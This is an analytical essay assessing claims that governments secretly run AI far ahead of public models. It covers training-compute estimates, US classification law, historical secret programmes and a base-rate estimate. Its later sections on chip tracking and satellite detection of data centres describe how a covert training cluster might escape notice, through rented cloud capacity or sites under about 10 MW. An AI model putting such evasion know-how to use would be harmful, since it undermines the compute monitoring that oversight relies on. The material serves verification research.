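# Secret government AI and the hidden rollout of advanced AI: how to assess the claims

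## What exactly is being claimed

The claim about secret government AI is that a state, nearly always the United States, has artificial intelligence well ahead of anything the public can use and keeps it in classified laboratories. A related claim about the economy is that the AI products people use at work are weakened copies of something much stronger, which governments or companies release in controlled steps so that society has time to adjust. These ideas are more common outside the AI field than inside it, where most people think that a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models.

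Budwell (2025) makes strong versions of both claims in *The Hidden AGI*, an investment column from July 2025. Budwell argues from the history of the internet and GPS, which came out of military or government research years before consumers had them. Assuming a usual lag of five to ten years, Budwell concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all mental work) may already be running in classified facilities, and that public chatbots are cut-down versions of it. The data centres now being built would then deploy something that already exists, while somebody prepares humanity for the news.

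Budwell named no site, document or witness, relying instead on the analogy with GPS, remarks by technology executives, and share prices, including those of Nvidia, Palantir and the quantum-computing firm IonQ. Budwell held positions in all three companies. If anything, the executives' remarks suggest that AGI had not yet been built. Budwell quoted OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, as excited that AGI was coming and as warning that it would take a while and be hard.

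Believers have better arguments than these. A government would have a strong reason to hide an AI that promised a decisive military advantage. Officials kept the Manhattan Project secret from Harry Truman while he was vice president. A government could also work through private companies, so its scientists would not have to disappear from public life. Sceptics answer that chips, buildings and money on the necessary scale are hard to hide, that the leading researchers are still in public view, and that the American military no longer has the wide technical lead it had around 1960. Many sceptics also concede that agencies may well have narrow tools of their own, or company models with fewer restrictions than the public gets. The phrase "secret government AI" covers both this possibility and Budwell's much stronger claim.

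### What a frontier model is, and what it takes to make one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, and training sets their values. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and learns to behave as an assistant.

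Developers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimated that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ operations. Using Epoch's database, Poleg estimated in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A companion chart by Poleg puts the highest power draw of any run at over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city uses.

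Some frontier models need less computation. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, warned that schemes to police AI by monitoring large computing clusters may therefore miss dangerous projects, though a reply noted that Anthropic's very largest models may have used more. Secret programmes could escape notice for the same reason. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in real training, so 10²⁶ operations would occupy some 29,000 chips for 100 days. A determined government could plausibly hide a cluster of that size, although it would also need computing power for the many experiments that come before the final training run.

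Running a model is a separate expense. The operator loads the finished numbers onto chips, which compute every answer afresh, so the cost grows with use. A modest cluster of chips can serve a few thousand analysts, but a mass product needs a much larger fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's fleet at 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, with the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Such fleets sit in warehouses full of specialised chips. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Epoch tracks their progress with satellite images and permits.

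### What "classified" means

In the United States, the word has a legal definition, set out in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. An official with the proper authority may classify information only if three conditions are met. The government must own the information, control it, or have had it produced; the information must fall into a listed category, such as weapons systems or technology relating to national security; and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The level is Confidential if the expected damage is ordinary, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

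The ownership condition matters because a model that a company has built for itself and not yet released is ordinarily a trade secret, however powerful it is. The government can also classify information about AI without having a secret model. For example, the tests used to decide which company models count as sensitive may be classified, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

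To see classified information, a person needs a clearance (a favourable eligibility decision), a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know" that particular information. For exceptionally vulnerable secrets, a few senior officials can set up a special access programme, which has stricter entry rules and limits how many people have access. AI is hard to fit into this system. Fortune (2026) quoted Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, on what would happen if every analyst's AI assistant knew all of an agency's secrets: "Compartmentalization goes out the window." A secret AI is also hard to hide because it is most valuable when many people use it, and each of them then knows that it exists.

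Some legislators would have to know as well. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the Pentagon may not start a special access programme until it has notified the defence committees of Congress and 30 days have passed. The Secretary of Defense can leave sensitive details out of the regular reports, but must then give them to the chairman and the senior minority member of each committee. The law counts four committees and two subcommittees as defence committees, so at least about a dozen members of Congress, from both parties, would know about a lawful Pentagon programme. Officials can break the law, however, and programmes outside the Pentagon come under other rules.

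Secrecy is also meant to expire, by default after ten years. Officials can set a term of up to 25 years, and only a few kinds of secret, such as the identities of human sources and key designs for weapons of mass destruction, may stay classified longer. In practice, declassification runs late. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, reported more than 1,200 appeals waiting for a ruling, over half of them brought because an agency had missed its deadline. Papers about a secret AI programme from the 2020s would therefore probably still be classified, so their absence is almost no evidence about whether such a programme exists.

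### Four versions of the claim

The boldest version is that the government has built an **independent secret system**, an AI that the public doesn't know about and that is well ahead of the AI companies' best models. Budwell mostly had this version in mind. At one point, though, Budwell argued directly from a lead in classified facilities to the conclusion that "the private sector" already had AGI, which is a separate claim about a different group.

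**Privileged access** means that a government uses company models that the public cannot use, or can use only in a restricted form. Some of this access is documented. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes OpenAI releasing one version of a model widely with strong safeguards and a more permissive version to vetted cyber defenders. The online post *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI* predicts that AI above a certain level will go mainly to the state, through partnerships that amount to a kind of nationalisation, although companies would still build the models.

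An **unreleased company model** is one that an AI company has trained and may use internally but has not offered to the public. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the leading mathematics olympiad and would not reach the public for months, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Unreleased models are usually estimated to be only months ahead of public ones. In April 2025, AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guessed that three to nine months pass between a capability first existing and its announcement. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* puts the lead at about two months in early 2026. The institute, a think tank friendly to the Trump administration, complained that the government could not see these models, which is roughly the reverse of what Budwell believes.

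**Hidden deployment** is the use in the economy of AI whose capabilities are kept secret from the public. The ordinary alternative is **gradual diffusion**, in which a publicly known technology spreads through firms and households at uneven speed. The two can look alike from inside a single workplace. If an employer installs a capable AI system two years after its public release, a clerk there sees AI arrive suddenly and from above, just as they would under hidden deployment.

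| | Who would have to know | What would have to exist | Lead over the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent secret system | Researchers, chip suppliers, builders, budget officials, some legislators | Chips and buildings for training, outside the companies' known fleets | Years; five to ten for Budwell |
| Privileged access | Some company staff, and the officials who use the model | A secure connection, or a copy on government machines | Weeks or months; sometimes only looser restrictions |
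| Unreleased company model | Company staff, possibly thousands | Nothing beyond the company's own data centres | About two to nine months |
| Hidden deployment | The operator, and whoever supplies the AI to firms under a false description | Enough chips to serve much of an economy | Unstated in most tellings; years for Budwell |
| Gradual diffusion | Nobody has a secret to keep | The data centres everyone knows about | None |

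How believable a version of the claim is depends mostly on the size of the asserted lead. If a secret laboratory used the same methods as the companies and got ahead only by training on more chips, the compute it needed could be estimated. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a one-year lead over Grok 4 would take about 2.5×10²⁷ operations, or some 720,000 H100s for 100 days. That is about the size of the largest data centre Epoch knows of, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which cost $35 billion. A five-year lead would take about 3,000 times Grok 4's compute, or some 450 million H100s over the same 100 days, more than 250 times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

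No government has that, so anyone who believes in a long lead has to claim that the secret laboratory has far better methods. This is possible in principle, and better methods are presumably how Anthropic reached the frontier with 10²⁶ operations. But a group of researchers would have to be years ahead of everyone at the companies, and none of their ideas could have leaked or occurred to anybody else.

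Hidden deployment has a different weak point, which is the amount of hardware it needs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at once, if they used frontier models. Secretly running ten million agents at once would take between 6% and 30% of that memory. A government could hardly buy that much unnoticed. But companies already own large fleets of chips, and outsiders who count the chips cannot tell which model is running on them, so claims of hidden deployment by a company also need to be checked against economic data.

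### How a modest fact becomes a large claim

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This was awkward because the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, whose leaders were calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had limited Mythos to around 40 organisations because of the model's hacking abilities, and had publicly named 12 of them. Axios did not know what the NSA did with the model, but other organisations mostly used it to look for security holes in their own systems.

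This is good evidence of privileged access. A later retelling, AI Productivity's *NSA Using Anthropic's Restricted Mythos Model Despite Pentagon Dispute*, grouped Mythos with "government-restricted AI systems" that typically require security clearances, and described it as existing entirely outside the normal cycle of product announcements. The article still credits Anthropic with the model, but it presents a restriction that the company chose and announced as a government restriction. A reader who remembers only that the NSA has a restricted AI the public has never seen could easily reach Budwell's claim without learning any new facts.

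The original report is, if anything, slight evidence against an independent secret system. An agency whose own model was years ahead would have had little reason to use Mythos, which came from a supplier its own department was trying to cut off. This evidence is weak, because the agency might have wanted Mythos for comparison or as cover, but it is stronger than anything in the story that supports the existence of a secret system.

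### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with how often governments have kept comparable programmes secret, because that base rate gives a starting probability before anyone looks at AI. The next things to check are the chips, power and buildings that an independent secret system would need, followed by people, money and how long large secrets last. Then there is what classified government AI is known to do, and how governments behaved in 2026 when companies produced models that alarmed them, since officials who already had something better would presumably have reacted differently. After that, company release dates show how far unreleased models run ahead, and economic data can help to separate hidden deployment from gradual diffusion. It is worth estimating a probability for each version of the claim only after these steps.

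## Setting a starting probability from past secret programmes

The base rate for an independent secret system depends on how often a government has been years ahead of everyone else in a technology without the public knowing. Budwell's two examples, the internet and GPS, don't qualify. Governments paid for both, but researchers published the designs of the early internet as they worked, and the Pentagon was open about its navigation satellites. The examples are evidence that a government can develop a technology first, but not that it can do so secretly.

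In each real case, it matters both how many years ahead the state was and how long it kept its work secret. These two periods can differ by decades.

### Secret leads in cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand, and managing the keys was difficult for armed forces. *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, by James Ellis of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, traces the idea of doing without a shared key to a wartime Bell Telephone report. In the scheme it described, the receiver of a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so an eavesdropper hears only noise even though the speakers share no secret. In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could work in a similar way, but he had no practical method.

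A GCHQ colleague, Clifford Cocks, supplied a workable method in November 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it takes the original primes, which are very hard to recover. Three academics at MIT wrote up nearly the same method, now called RSA, in April 1977, less than three and a half years after Cocks. GCHQ had the general idea about six years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman made it public in 1976.

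GCHQ kept its invention of non-secret encryption secret long after it had lost its lead. An NSA official wrote in October 1976 that the technique was no longer secret, according to Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, but GCHQ didn't disclose its work until December 1997. For the two decades in between, it was hiding only that it had got there first. Even that had begun to leak by 1982, when Diffie took Ellis to a pub and asked how he had come to invent the technique. Ellis wouldn't say. Diffie has since accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

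GCHQ's lead was also less useful than it sounds. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that GCHQ never understood the significance of its discovery. Soldiers get their keys through the chain of command and seldom need to write to strangers, so the idea of digital signatures didn't occur to GCHQ's mathematicians. The first military device to use public-key methods came in the 1980s, long after academics had developed them openly. Ellis conceded that GCHQ had also failed to anticipate one major class of public-key schemes, though these turned out to be weak.

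American experts had a longer lead in codebreaking. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a known way, studies how the difference changes through the cipher, and uses the results to work back to the secret key. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that the IBM team behind DES, which became the US government's standard cipher in 1977, knew of this attack by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret because publishing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries. Outsiders published some of the ideas in 1988 and the method itself in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon applied it to DES. The American lead was therefore 14 to 16 years.

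This is the best cryptographic precedent for people who believe in secret AI, because the lead was long and a company helped to keep the secret for two decades. But hardly anyone outside was working in the field. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* reports that the government's first public call for a cipher, in May 1973, drew no usable algorithm. Schneier recalled in *The Legacy of DES* that when IBM submitted its design, nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyse it.

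### Secret aircraft and satellites

The F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, was a more industrial secret. The US Air Force decided to develop it in late 1978, flew it in June 1981 and had it ready for war by October 1983, but the Pentagon didn't admit it existed until November 1988. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Black Jet* (1990) gives the cost as $6.56 billion for 59 aircraft, perhaps $15–20 billion at today's prices. The base at Tonopah, in the Nevada desert, had 54 hangars and housing for 2,500 military staff and 1,000 civilians. A contractor flew them in and out on about 300 flights a month, and their families didn't know where they went each week.

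The secret had begun to leak long before 1988. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) says that the Secretary of Defense confirmed the existence of stealth technology in 1980, though for a bomber. After an F-117 crashed in California in July 1986, the Washington Post reported that about 50 stealth aircraft were operational (roughly double the true number), and the Sacramento Bee described the base. Two more crashes in 1987 led reporters to the unit. By the end of 1988, so much was public that the Pentagon could no longer justify the cost of total secrecy. Lockheed had also built the aircraft partly from existing parts, taking the engines from a Navy fighter, the navigation system from the B-52 and the brakes from a business jet, so the secret lead was limited to being hard to see on radar.

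CORONA, the first American photographic spy satellite, had a longer lead over civilians than any of these. It returned its first pictures in August 1960. The early cameras could make out details about 8 metres across, and later ones about 2 metres. The first civilian satellite to match the early cameras, France's SPOT 1, flew in 1986, some 25 years later. The Soviet Union, however, had its own photographic satellites by 1962. Civilians were so far behind because almost nobody outside government had both the means to launch a satellite and a reason to photograph airfields.

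The government flew CORONA until 1972 and declassified it in 1995. The agency in charge, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), dates from 1961, but officials didn't acknowledge it until September 1992. By the 1990s it relied on tens of thousands of contractors. The New York Times had mentioned the agency in 1971, and a Senate committee exposed it by accident in 1973, so officials spent about twenty years refusing to confirm what newspaper readers could already know. The NRO hid its money more successfully. In 1995 the Washington Post reported that the agency had built up at least $1 billion in unspent funds without telling the CIA, the Pentagon or Congress. But outside researchers found its new headquarters through blueprints filed with an ordinary building permit application.

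### Technologies in which governments followed companies

A fair count should also include cases in which a government had strong reasons to want a lead but didn't get one. In 1962 the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits made in the country. By 1968 it bought a little over a third, and chip makers increasingly designed for other customers. In 1980 the Pentagon started a large programme to improve military chips because the ones in its weapons had fallen behind commercial ones. One exception is the US Navy's F-14 fighter, which by 1970 had a set of chips that some engineers regard as the first microprocessor. That lead was short, because Intel began selling a microprocessor about a year later, but the Navy blocked publication until 1998.

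In cloud computing, the intelligence agencies were customers. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and the CIA signed a contract for its own Amazon cloud in 2013. The NSA based its Accumulo database on a design Google had published two years before the work began. These agencies had money and talented staff, but companies with millions of customers had run into the same problems earlier and on a larger scale.

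| Case | Lead over outsiders | Years of secrecy | People | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography, GCHQ | About 6 years for the idea, under 4 for a workable method | 28 (1970–1997) | Three main inventors | Desks and paper |
| Differential cryptanalysis, IBM and NSA | 14–16 years | 20 (1974–1994) | Ten named IBM developers, plus consultants and NSA staff | Ordinary offices |
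| F-117 | No civilian rival; in service 5 years before acknowledgement | 10 (1978–1988) | 3,500 at the base, plus Lockheed's staff | 54 hangars and a 12,000-foot runway |
| CORONA and the NRO | About 25 years over civilians, about 2 over the Soviet Union | 36 for CORONA, 31 for the NRO | Tens of thousands of contractors by the 1990s | 145 missions, with launches in plain view |
| Microprocessors | About a year at first, then behind | 28 for the F-14 chips | A small design team | Chip factories |
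| Cloud computing | None; the CIA was about 7 years behind | None | Company staff | Company data centres |

### Was the NSA 20 to 30 years ahead?

In an online discussion of secret government AI, a commenter who had worked in cryptography said the NSA was 20 to 30 years ahead of public research, and that its mathematicians mostly ignored academic work because it was so far behind. Other participants inferred that an agency with the same lead in AI should be close to AGI.

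The cases with known dates don't support a figure that high. Differential cryptanalysis comes closest, at about 16 years, but it dates from a time when public cryptography research barely existed. GCHQ's lead was three to six years, and in one class of schemes academics were ahead. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician quoted by Bomgardner, also warned in 1979 that the agency's technical advantage would "certainly be eroded" as others discovered and spread ideas that only the agency had known.

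Outside research is far stronger today. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks that its researchers had found with a company model. One was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other was on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The NSA may have already known of these attacks, and nobody outside the agency can check, so the commenter could still be right about cryptography. But the commenter saw no reason to extend the claim to AI, because the agency had been recruiting pure mathematicians rather than the engineers and programmers that AI requires.

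### The elliptic-curve seeds

The same commenter accused the NSA of steering the public towards elliptic-curve cryptography because the agency knew how to exploit it. Part of that suspicion concerned a set of standard curves that NIST, the American standards institute, published in 2000. These curves are equations that computers use to sign and encrypt data. Their constants came from long numbers called seeds, which the NSA had supplied without explanation. A scrambling function turned each seed into a constant, so the NSA couldn't pick a weak curve directly, but it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a flaw that only the NSA knew about.

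People had reason to worry, because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). The innocent explanation for the seeds was also suspiciously convenient. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) repeats a recollection that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made them from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas later tried to reconstruct the seeds but had forgotten the phrase. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the phrase, and Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, passed on a prediction that finding it would be a devastating blow to the backdoor theory.

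The answer came in October 2026. An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The seeds had not come from a joke but from an ordinary random-number generator, which somebody had started from the computer's clock, taking 20 bytes at a time until a candidate gave a valid curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure independently and got the published seeds. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

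This leaves very little room for a backdoor. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could have chosen any of them as a starting time, and then any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits. The best-known proposal for rigging the seeds needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. The NSA skipped roughly half of the valid candidates, and nobody knows why, but Valsorda's allowance of 16 candidates generously covers this.

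Outsiders suspected a hidden NSA advantage in the design of DES, in these seeds and in Dual_EC_DRBG, and they were right only about Dual_EC_DRBG. Many people took IBM's silence about DES as a sign of a trap door, but IBM was protecting the knowledge that made the cipher strong. The seeds went unexplained because, as Robinson (2026) put it in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, "nobody could remember exactly how they'd made them". Three cases are too few for a percentage, but they show that an unexplained government decision isn't proof of a secret capability. A company's model also cleared up the mystery of the seeds, which had embarrassed the NSA for years. That makes it slightly harder to believe that the NSA has a superior AI, but only slightly, since the agency may not have cared enough to try.

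### What the secret leads had in common

In all four cases of a real lead, the state was the main or nearly the only customer for the secret part. Armies wanted codes, codebreaking, stealth aircraft and spy satellites decades before anyone else would pay for them. The Manhattan Project fits this pattern too. The secret lead in cryptography shrank once banks and software companies wanted it. DES began with a bank that wanted to protect its cash machines.

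AI is far from meeting this condition. Companies build frontier models to sell to businesses and the public, and would do so even if no government bought any. Thousands of researchers outside government are working on the same problems, whereas Ellis and Cocks had almost no competition and still lost their lead within a few years.

The two cryptographic leads also needed few people and cheap inputs. An AI programme could resemble them in one respect, because a handful of people could think of a better training method and keep it quiet. But they could not get far without testing it. An idea in cryptography needs a proof or some modest computation, while a training method has to work in large models, and even an economical frontier run ties up tens of thousands of chips for months.

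Large, expensive programmes can keep their capabilities secret. The government hid what the F-117 and CORONA could do for years, but it failed to hide that something was going on. People could see the CORONA rockets, so the government had to explain them with a cover story about scientific research. A secret AI laboratory on the same scale might keep its results secret for a long time while outsiders knew about the site, the budget or the contractor.

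### The secrets missing from the count

Any list of past secrets leaves out the ones governments are still keeping. According to Ellis, officials normally allow disclosures about cryptography only after it is clear that secrecy has no further benefit. The known cases are therefore mostly secrets that were no longer worth keeping. If the NSA made a discovery in 1995 that still helps it read other countries' messages, that discovery would not be in the table. Long leads are especially likely to be missing because they stay useful for longest.

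In the table, word of GCHQ's work took about 12 years to reach Diffie, outsiders took 16 to publish differential cryptanalysis, newspapers took 8 to report that stealth aircraft were operational, and the press took 10 to mention the NRO. The average delay is between 11 and 12 years, and the true average must be higher because the table leaves out secrets that never came out. Language models have been worth hiding only since about 2020, so a secret programme to build them would be about six years old. Given these delays, it would not be surprising if nobody had exposed it yet.

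Missing cases justify raising the base rate somewhat and being less sure of it, but adding imagined secret leads to the count would assume the conclusion. The selection problem can also make the base rate too high, because failed secret programmes rarely become famous, and neither do the many occasions when an agency looked at a technology and bought it from a company.

### A starting range

Simply counting the cases in the table doesn't give a useful starting probability. Four of the six (67%) involved a substantial secret lead, but those four were included because the state was ahead.

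It is better to choose a group of technologies without looking at whether a state led in them. AI has a mass commercial market, so we can compare it with ten other technologies that acquired one after about 1970: microprocessors, memory chips, personal computers, relational databases, graphics chips, flash memory, lithium-ion batteries, web search, smartphones and cloud computing. No secret government lead of more than two years has come to light in any of them, but the true rate is probably not zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so if something has happened s times in n cases, the estimate is (s + 1) / (n + 2). With none in ten, that is 1/12, or about 8%. If a government had such a lead in one of the ten and nobody has discovered it, the estimate is 2/12, or about 17%.

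These estimates give the chance that a state is *ever* secretly ahead in a technology, but believers claim that one is ahead now. GCHQ's lead in a workable method would cover about 7% of the half-century since the early 1970s, and the lead in differential cryptanalysis about 32%. Multiplying the low estimate by the smaller share gives about 0.6%, and multiplying the high estimate by the larger share gives about 5%. AI matters more to armies than smartphones or batteries do, which is a reason to raise the bottom of the range. A sensible starting range for an independent secret system is therefore **1% to 5%**, with 2% as a single figure for calculations.

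The arithmetic is more precise than the judgments behind it. With five technologies on the list instead of ten, the 8% would be 14%, and with twenty it would be 5%. The choice of group matters more. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI belongs with codes and spy satellites, and that a state is secretly ahead in such fields a third of the time. That adds nearly 7 percentage points, and the starting range becomes roughly 7% to 11%. This position is defensible for someone impressed by AI's military value, but it is hard to reconcile with the size of the commercial market.

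The range is for a lead of more than two years. Budwell's claim of a five-to-ten-year lead should start lower, because among the cryptographic cases only the lead in differential cryptanalysis clearly lasted that long, and there were very few competitors. A declassified lead in any mass-market technology, or signs that governments were becoming the main buyers of frontier AI, would raise the range.

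The range accounts for AI's commercial market but not for the chips, staff and money a secret programme would need. Those are separate evidence and can move the probability a long way in either direction. Anyone who has already lowered the starting figure because of them would be counting them twice.

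## Checking chips, power and buildings

Hardware is the part of the claim that outsiders can check best. Even a laboratory that kept its results secret for decades would have to get chips from somebody, power them and get rid of the heat.

### Counting the chips

Very few companies can make the chips that frontier models need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. A government could design its own chip, but it would almost certainly need a known manufacturer to make it.

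Suppliers' sales are therefore a good place to look. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each supplier has delivered, mainly from revenue figures and analysts' reports, and then assigns the chips to owners. Using these estimates, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips have a known corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

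These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips count as more than one H100-equivalent each (Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3), so a million missing H100-equivalents could be fewer than half a million physical chips.

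The million is also a judgment, not a count. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists small cloud companies, firms that train their own models, state-backed projects and research bodies such as the US national laboratories among the "other" owners. CoreWeave, the largest of the small cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of data centres, enough for well over half a million H100-equivalents. Most of the 3.36 million therefore probably belong to ordinary owners too small for Epoch to list.

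A government that bought chips secretly would probably fall into the same group. But suppliers record revenue when chips reach the immediate customer, who may only be assembling servers for someone else. If a contractor bought chips for a classified site and analysts assumed they were for its own cloud business, Epoch would count them as traced, so the upper limit is not strict.

Epoch AI estimated that, at the end of 2025, Meta's main AI laboratory used about a million H100-equivalents of computing power and SpaceXAI, the laboratory behind Grok, used about 615,000. To match Meta, a government would have needed practically all of the world's unaccounted-for chips, most of which are presumably held by obscure firms and smugglers.

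### Who owns a chip, who uses it and where it is

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you where it is or who uses it. Epoch counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so its data lists very few under OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs. For example, Amazon can own a chip, keep it in Indiana and rent it to Anthropic. The terms for a particular site are often secret.

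A government could rent computing power from a cloud company. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. One per cent of what they own is more than 140,000 H100-equivalents, which is plenty for a frontier training run. Someone counting chips from outside wouldn't notice a classified customer renting that much. The cloud company's own staff might, so a government that rented would have less need to hide buildings but would depend on those employees to keep the secret.

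Public knowledge of where the chips are has improved quickly. When Epoch AI began mapping large sites in late 2025, it had located only about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. That share, which Koopmanschap and Barten used, covered 13 American sites with 2.5 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026 Epoch AI had mapped 44%, across 86 sites. Its *Methodology* gives 46% for 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

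The public map therefore still doesn't show where about half of the world's AI chips are. Few of them are likely to be secret, because Epoch looks for the biggest sites first, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and until recently concentrated on the United States.

The newer map also suggests that the number of unaccounted chips has grown. Epoch AI lists 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. If they are all as densely equipped as the largest ones, they hold between 12 and 19 million H100-equivalents. If that is 46% of the world total, the total would be between 26 and 41 million. If one in twenty is still unaccounted for, that is 1.3 to 2 million. This is a rough calculation because the 46% is very uncertain. The figure of one million describes the end of 2025.

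### What gives a data centre away

Epoch's searches usually start with a tip. After a New York Times article mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

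Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a factory or warehouse. A warehouse of the same size tends to have lorries and loading areas around its edges. Cooling is the most useful of the three features because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch calls it "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption" in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

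The method can be accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. Where Epoch could check its power estimates against other evidence, such as a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of the power that evidence implied.

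Finding a site without a tip is much harder. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, satellite images are well suited to following construction but poorly suited to discovering data centres from scratch. Epoch also relies on company announcements and permits, which a secret programme would try to avoid. Some buildings also lack the usual features. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

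### The 10-megawatt line

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out a data centre above about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power some 10,000 H100 chips. Their main evidence is a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

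The difference comes mostly from the cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre normally needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. Its chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A 1 MW data centre can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a hotel. At 0.1 MW, about 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

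The line has hardly moved with newer chips. The biggest sites on Epoch's list have between 7,900 and 12,400 H100-equivalents per 10 MW of computing equipment. But the line is less firm than a perfect detection rate above 10 MW suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis. The detection rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a program that flagged every large building would also find every data centre. The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone were determined to hide a cluster, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the top of that range would be difficult.

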